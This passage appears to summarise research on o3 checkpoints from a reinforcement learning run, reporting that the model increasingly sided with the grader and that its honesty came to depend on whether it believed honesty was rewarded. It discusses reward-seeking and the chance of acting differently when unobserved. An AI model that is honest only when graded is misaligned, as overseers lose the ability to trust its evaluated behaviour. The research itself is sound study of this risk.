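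The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, its preference between them stayed close to zero. In another test, the model had to break a promise to complete a task. The later version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

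These results are evidence against the view that reward only instills habits, at least for language models. They don't settle whether such a model pursues reward for its own sake or pursues the grader's approval for some other purpose, because the test would give the same result in either case. This distinction may matter less to a designer than the fact that the model's behavior depends on its beliefs about grading. A model that is honest because it believes a grader rewards honesty would pass a graded test of honesty, but might behave differently if it believed nobody was grading.
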